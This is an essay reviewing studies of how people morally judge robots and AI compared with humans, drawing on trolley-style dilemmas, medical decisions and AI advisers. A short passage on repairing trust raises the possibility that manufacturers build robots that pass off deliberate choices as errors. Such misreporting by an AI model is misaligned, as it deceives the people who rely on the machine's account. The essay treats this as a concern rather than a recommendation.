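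People may also judge machines differently because they think machines have less of a mind. Psychologists often divide perceived mind into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) varied the two separately. The study had valid answers from 625 people in the United Kingdom, who each read about a character called Alice. Alice was either a human or one of four machines, with high or low agency and high or low experience. Participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional her conduct was in nine scenarios, such as plagiarizing song lyrics or swerving to avoid a tree and injuring a pedestrian.

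The researchers modeled wrongness (W) as depending on perceived harm (H), perceived intention (I) and the two combined:

W = b₁H + b₂I + b₃HI

| | Harm (b₁) | Intention (b₂) | Harm × intention (b₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.226 |
| Machines | 0.334 | 0.216 | 0.158 |

Harm affected people's judgments of a machine more than their judgments of a human, while intention mattered more for the human at every level of harm. Harm and intention were each scored from 0 to 1. When people saw no intention, going from no harm to the greatest harm raised how wrong they judged a machine's action to be by 0.33, and a human's by 0.20. When they saw full intention, the increases were 0.49 and 0.43. When the machine had more agency, people judged it more like the human, giving less weight to harm and more to intention. More experience did not have this effect.

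This could explain the coal-mine results. People who judge a robot mainly by harm will object when it lets four miners die, and people who judge a man by his intentions will object when he sends a train at someone. But the same reasoning wrongly predicts that people will want a robot lifeguard to save two people instead of one, and that they will blame a machine more than a pilot for canceling the strike. The nine scenarios were also mostly accidents, biased decisions and minor offenses. Only one made Alice weigh lives against each other, by having her choose between saving half a town for certain and taking a 50% chance of saving everyone.

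Hristova and Grinberg's finding about the humanoid robot Keido also fits poorly with this explanation. Keido had human thoughts and feelings, but people rated his decisions about the same as the automated system's.

Researchers can also vary how much mind people see in a robot by changing its appearance. Research in Helsinki on the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at robots that look almost but not quite human, complicates Malle and Scheutz's 2016 suggestion that people judge a humanoid robot much like a human. Laakasuo (2023), in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, showed 624 people a photorealistic image of a human or one of four robots and asked them to rate how moral its decisions were in footbridge-type dilemmas. People condemned utilitarian decisions more when a creepy robot made them than when a human or a pleasant-looking robot did. They approved of deontological decisions more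 when a creepy robot made them. The interaction was modest (p = .03), and the effect did not appear in a second experiment that showed only a symbolic face. In earlier work, people judged creepy robots as less moral whichever decision the robots made.

The creepiest robot scored almost as high as the human on perceived mind. If people judged machines differently only because machines seem to lack minds, they should have judged this robot most like a human. The other creepy robot scored no higher on perceived mind than the two pleasant ones, so a creepier robot does not always seem to have more of a mind. Laakasuo doubts that mind perception is the only explanation.

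The wording of a story can also suggest that an agent has a mind. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* found that participants held a human more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones when the stories described mental states. After the researchers removed those descriptions and clarified the question about responsibility, people gave both humans and robots more credit for good consequences. People may assume a charitable explanation when a story does not mention a guilty state of mind. Small differences in how a story describes an agent's thinking could therefore change how people judge a robot compared with a human.

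### Whether the machine is competent

Finally, people may doubt a machine's ability to make the decision well. Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, in *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), ran eight experiments with 5,837 people on end-of-life care, mostly for unconscious patients. Participants approved less of an AI doctor's decision to withdraw life support than of a human doctor's. The gap remained when the AI only recommended the decision. In two of the experiments, the researchers traced part of the gap to a belief that the AI was incompetent and to the difficulty of getting an explanation from it.

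The gap in approval between AI and human doctors appeared only for some decisions, whereas simple distrust of AI doctors would lower approval of all their decisions. There was no gap when the doctors kept the patient on life support, or in cases of active euthanasia, such as giving a lethal injection or removing a respirator at the patient's demand. Doubts about competence can explain both exceptions with added assumptions. Keeping a patient alive leaves time to correct a mistake, and a patient who asks to die has already made the judgment that people might not trust an AI to make. Laakasuo and colleagues point to patient autonomy as one of two factors that existing theories do not predict.

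Doubt about a robot's competence is a weaker explanation for the trolley results. It fits one trolley experiment in which Chinese students gave an AI extra blame, but they did not do so in the next experiment. It also fits poorly with the 2015 coal mine study, in which far fewer people said it was wrong for a robot to send a train toward a man than for a repairman to do so. People who doubted the robot's judgment should have been especially uneasy about letting it make that decision.

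## Should robots be built to meet these expectations?

The 2015 study concludes that a robot needs moral decision-making that can meet people's expectations, and that it must be able to explain any decision that does not meet them. Scheutz and Malle give the example of a self-driving car that can hit a pedestrian, endanger its driver or swerve into oncoming traffic. Any of these actions could kill someone, even though nobody designed the car as a weapon. Scheutz and Malle therefore want researchers to find out what ordinary people expect of such machines.

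### Explaining an unpopular decision

The ability to explain a decision is the less controversial half of this recommendation, because it doesn't require people to agree first on what the robot should do. Phillips and Malle address it in *The power of justifications to repair human-robot trust, even under moral disagreement*, which Brown University lists as a 2025 article in *Scientific Reports*. As the title indicates, they conclude that a justification can help restore trust even when people disagree with the robot's decision.

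Some explanations seem to repair trust better than others. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) compared two explanations that a human or robotic partner gave after a team ran into a hazard. The partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat, or that it had put the mission first and knowingly taken the fastest route. Admitting an error repaired every aspect of trust that the researchers measured. Explaining a choice repaired people's view of the partner's ability, but not of its benevolence or integrity. The results did not differ between human and robotic partners.

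A robot in a sacrificial dilemma has made a choice, so an honest explanation of its action is the kind that restores less trust. This result does not necessarily contradict Phillips and Malle, because telling people which goal the robot put first is different from arguing that the goal deserved priority. But it gives manufacturers an awkward incentive to build robots that pass off their choices as errors, since that might win back more trust.

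### From what people expect to what a robot should do

The other half of the recommendation is an argument about what engineers should build: people expect a robot at the switch to divert the train, robots should do what people expect of them, and so engineers should build robots that divert the train. An engineer who accepts this argument needs to know whether most people want the robot to save the four miners, but not whether they want the same from a repairman. The human-robot asymmetry matters if the engineer hopes to copy the norms that people already apply to each other.

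The argument must make clear whether "expect" means predict or demand. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report that people expect AI advisers to lean utilitarian but distrust advisers who do. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four preregistered studies from this project, with over 2,600 participants. People trusted AI advisers less than human ones, particularly when the AI based its advice on utilitarian principles. An adviser built to match people's predictions could therefore lose their trust, although people may judge a machine differently when it acts rather than only advises.

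What people say a robot should do is also hard to interpret. Most of Hristova and Grinberg's participants said that the machine should sacrifice one worker, yet in both 2015 experiments people on average blamed the robot more for intervening than for doing nothing. An engineer who followed the first result would build a robot that intervenes, even though one that did nothing would probably be blamed less.

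There are still good reasons to care what people think. People may refuse to work beside a machine whose decisions appall them, however well it performs its other tasks. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* cites research showing that people's trust in AI depends on whether they think a system is ethical and sincere, as well as on whether it works. Another reason is democratic, since the miners did not choose the robot's principles and engineers have no special authority to choose for them.

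However, acceptance and democratic legitimacy can conflict. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, cite a study in which people wanted self-driving cars to save the greatest number, unless they were the driver, in which case they wanted the car to save them. A manufacturer looking for buyers and a legislature looking for a fair rule would draw different conclusions from this study.

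Asking the public how robots should act also leaves a minority who object to the answer. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* summarizes a 2025 paper by the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, who examine crowdsourcing moral views, training on human feedback and writing a constitution as ways to give AI systems values. They argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to think the resulting answer is correct, or enough political legitimacy to impose it.

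The most basic objection is that people expecting a robot to act a certain way is not in itself a reason to build it that way. A majority can be wrong about when killing is justified, and a survey only records what the majority thinks. People's views in these experiments also seem to shift with the wording of the story and perhaps with the robot's appearance. An engineer who followed them closely might have to give a humanoid robot and a mechanical one different rules for the same mine, with the same lives at stake. The average asymmetry in blame is also too small to offer much basis for a special rule for robots.

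Expectations can still matter indirectly. If miners know that a robot will always divert a runaway train, they can avoid working on the side rail without protection. But this is a reason to make robots predictable, and a robot that never diverted the train would be just as predictable.

### When the engineers come into view

An engineer who decides to follow people's norms may find that people want a machine to act differently from a human in the same situation. Kneer and Viehoff, in *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (2025), call this a value fork. Their example is the allocation of scarce resources. Chen and Xie, in *The Alignment Target Problem* (2026), report that people in Kneer and Viehoff's study were more likely to say that an AI should put fairness ahead of the greatest total welfare than to say that a human should. In this case, people wanted the machine to be less utilitarian than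 the human.

Kneer and Viehoff do not expect value forks, where people want different choices from robots and humans, in standard trolley stories, because most people already favor the utilitarian choice for both. Means-end stories may be different. Chen and Xie cite a 2023 study by Chu and Liu in which more people wanted a robot to sacrifice one person for the others than wanted a human to do so. But Scheutz and Malle found no difference between robots and humans in judgments of wrongness or blame in their means-end story.

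Chen and Xie, of the University of Hong Kong, tested whether people would judge a robot differently if reminded that humans had programmed it. In August 2025 they recruited 1,002 American adults, with quotas to approximate the national population by sex, age and ethnicity. Each participant read one of four illustrated versions of the 2015 coal-mine story and judged either the repairman, the repair robot, the same robot with a statement that the company's engineers had programmed it, or the engineers themselves. Participants said whether it was permissible for the agent to divert the train (or, for the engineers, to program the robot to divert it) and whether the agent should do so.

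| Who participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Judgments of the repairman and the robot did not differ significantly, either on whether intervening was permissible or on whether they should do it. Chen and Xie note that this agrees with Malle and colleagues' 2025 article in *Cognition*, which found across thirteen studies that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in such dilemmas but blame humans less for inaction. Mentioning the programmers lowered approval of the robot's intervention by about 9 points on permissibility (p = .029) and 10 points on whether it should intervene (p = .008). The largest gap was between the robot described without its programmers and the engineers, at 13.4 points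 on whether they should intervene (p = .001).

Chen and Xie describe this as a marked shift toward deontological judgment, but about two-thirds of the people who judged the engineers still thought they should program the robot to sacrifice the miner. On the "should" question, judgments of the programmed robot and of the engineers did not differ significantly from judgments of the repairman. Only the 13.4-point gap would remain significant after a strict correction for the paper's ten comparisons.

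Chen and Xie conclude that designers of AI can follow the norms for a human in the situation, the norms for a machine in it, or the norms for a person who designs such a machine. But the evidence that people hold designers to a separate standard is thin. Participants judged the engineers and the programmed robot almost identically, so their answers seem to have depended on the mention of programming rather than on whom they were judging. People who read about the plain robot presumably also knew that someone had programmed it, so the study may be another example of how one added sentence can change the answers.

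Chen and Xie suggest that programming might trouble people because an engineer sets a rule for every future case, while a repairman makes a single decision. They also suggest that people may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. In explaining their answers, 12.4% of participants who read about the programmed robot objected mainly that robots lack moral agency, compared with 7.6% of those who read about the plain robot. A language model sorted these explanations, and Chen and Xie treat the results as tentative.

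The study also shows that judgments depend on whether people are asked what is permissible or what the agent should do. Of the 333 people who called the intervention impermissible, 89 said that the agent should do it anyway. Chen and Xie argue that a duty to save lives may outweigh the rule against killing without canceling it. But an engineer who consulted these participants would hear both that the robot is not allowed to divert the train and that it should.

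### Should the robot be the one to choose?

The coal-mine story is about what a robot at the switch should do, but Bigman and Gray asked whether a machine should make such decisions at all. In their first study, participants read that either a human driver or an autonomous program would make life-and-death decisions in a new car, then rated how acceptable this was on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.33 for the human and 2.80 for the program. A study of parole decisions found a similar gap.

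People might have assumed that the machine would decide badly, so later studies specified the outcome. In one story, a child faces paralysis after a car accident, and surgery could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him. When the child died, participants rated a doctor's role as decision-maker at 2.81 and a computer's at 1.91. In another study the surgery succeeded, and the ratings were 3.43 and 2.71. The computer was therefore less acceptable even when it made the same decision as the doctor with the same good result.

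The same person can reject a machine as the decision-maker and still have a view about what it should decide. A high share of people saying that a robot should intervene therefore does not mean that they would let a robot make the decision. Studies using military stories suggest that these two judgments can differ widely. In *AI in the Sky*, most of the participants who accepted the AI as a moral agent said that it should launch the missile. Bigman and Gray's participants gave a computer that decided on a drone strike an average acceptability rating of 1.90, compared with 3.53 for a colonel. The stories differed, so the results are not directly comparable.

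Bigman and Gray trace part of the aversion to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. Giving the computer an expressive voice and having it claim to have emotions did not make it significantly more acceptable. Expertise helped when participants chose between a doctor and a computer. Only 7% chose the computer when both had a success rate of 75%, but 72% chose it when its rate rose to 95%. When other participants rated only the doctor or only the computer, a higher success rate made no detectable difference.

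Most participants accepted a machine as an adviser. Of 100 participants, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the computer's recommendation, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 4 wanted the computer to decide. People may still give a machine's advice little moral weight. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, found that participants often questioned an AI adviser's moral understanding even when they agreed with its recommendation.

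Giving the robot an advisory role also does not solve the problem in the mine. If the train arrives before a human can answer, waiting for permission has the same effect as choosing not to act, and four miners die. When the company installs the robot, it has to settle who will decide.

### Are trolley stories a guide to real robots?

Real robots will rarely face a choice between two certain outcomes, and most of their moral problems will be less dramatic. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) proposes building vehicles around everyday conflicts of values, such as a choice between risking material damage and harming an animal. Even in Chen and Xie's study, some participants did not treat the outcomes as certain, and favored diverting the train because the single miner might feel the vibration and jump clear.

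Arnold and Scheutz, who both worked on the 2015 study, have called for more detailed cases. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* (2017), they argue that "overly individualized scenarios" with little detail about bodies and social interests are not sufficient guides to the ethical issues robots will raise, though they do not criticize trolley stories by name. They describe a robot attendant in a senior center whose conversations have improved one resident's mood. The resident has been eating sugary food against medical advice, and one evening asks the robot to stay late and keep a health matter secret. Staff rely on the robot to report signs of distress, and other residents want more of its time.

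Arnold and Scheutz think that such a case calls for negotiation more than a solution, and that no single interest may prevail completely. They suggest that the robot might do better to state the limits of its confidentiality, even if this disappoints the resident. On this view, a well-designed robot will sometimes have to fall short of the expectations of the person in front of it. They also want researchers to study robots in groups and over longer periods, including how people treat each other afterwards. A single judgment about a short story cannot capture these effects.

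The best reply is that the trolley story is useful because it leaves so much out. If people judged a robot attendant and a human nurse differently in the senior center, the cause could be privacy, medical authority, affection for the robot or many other things. In the mine, a researcher can make the rule against killing conflict with the duty to save lives, and change only whether the agent is a robot or a human. Scheutz and Malle can add that some deployed robots will face situations, however rare, in which every option causes harm.

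This reply justifies using the trolley story in experiments, but it does not show that robots should be designed to follow people's answers. That would make sense only if people's preferences carried over from one conflict to another. The evidence so far is discouraging. The pattern from the coal mine did not carry over to the lifeguard story of Sundvall and colleagues or to the drone strike, so an engineer who had drawn a general rule from it would have misjudged both cases.
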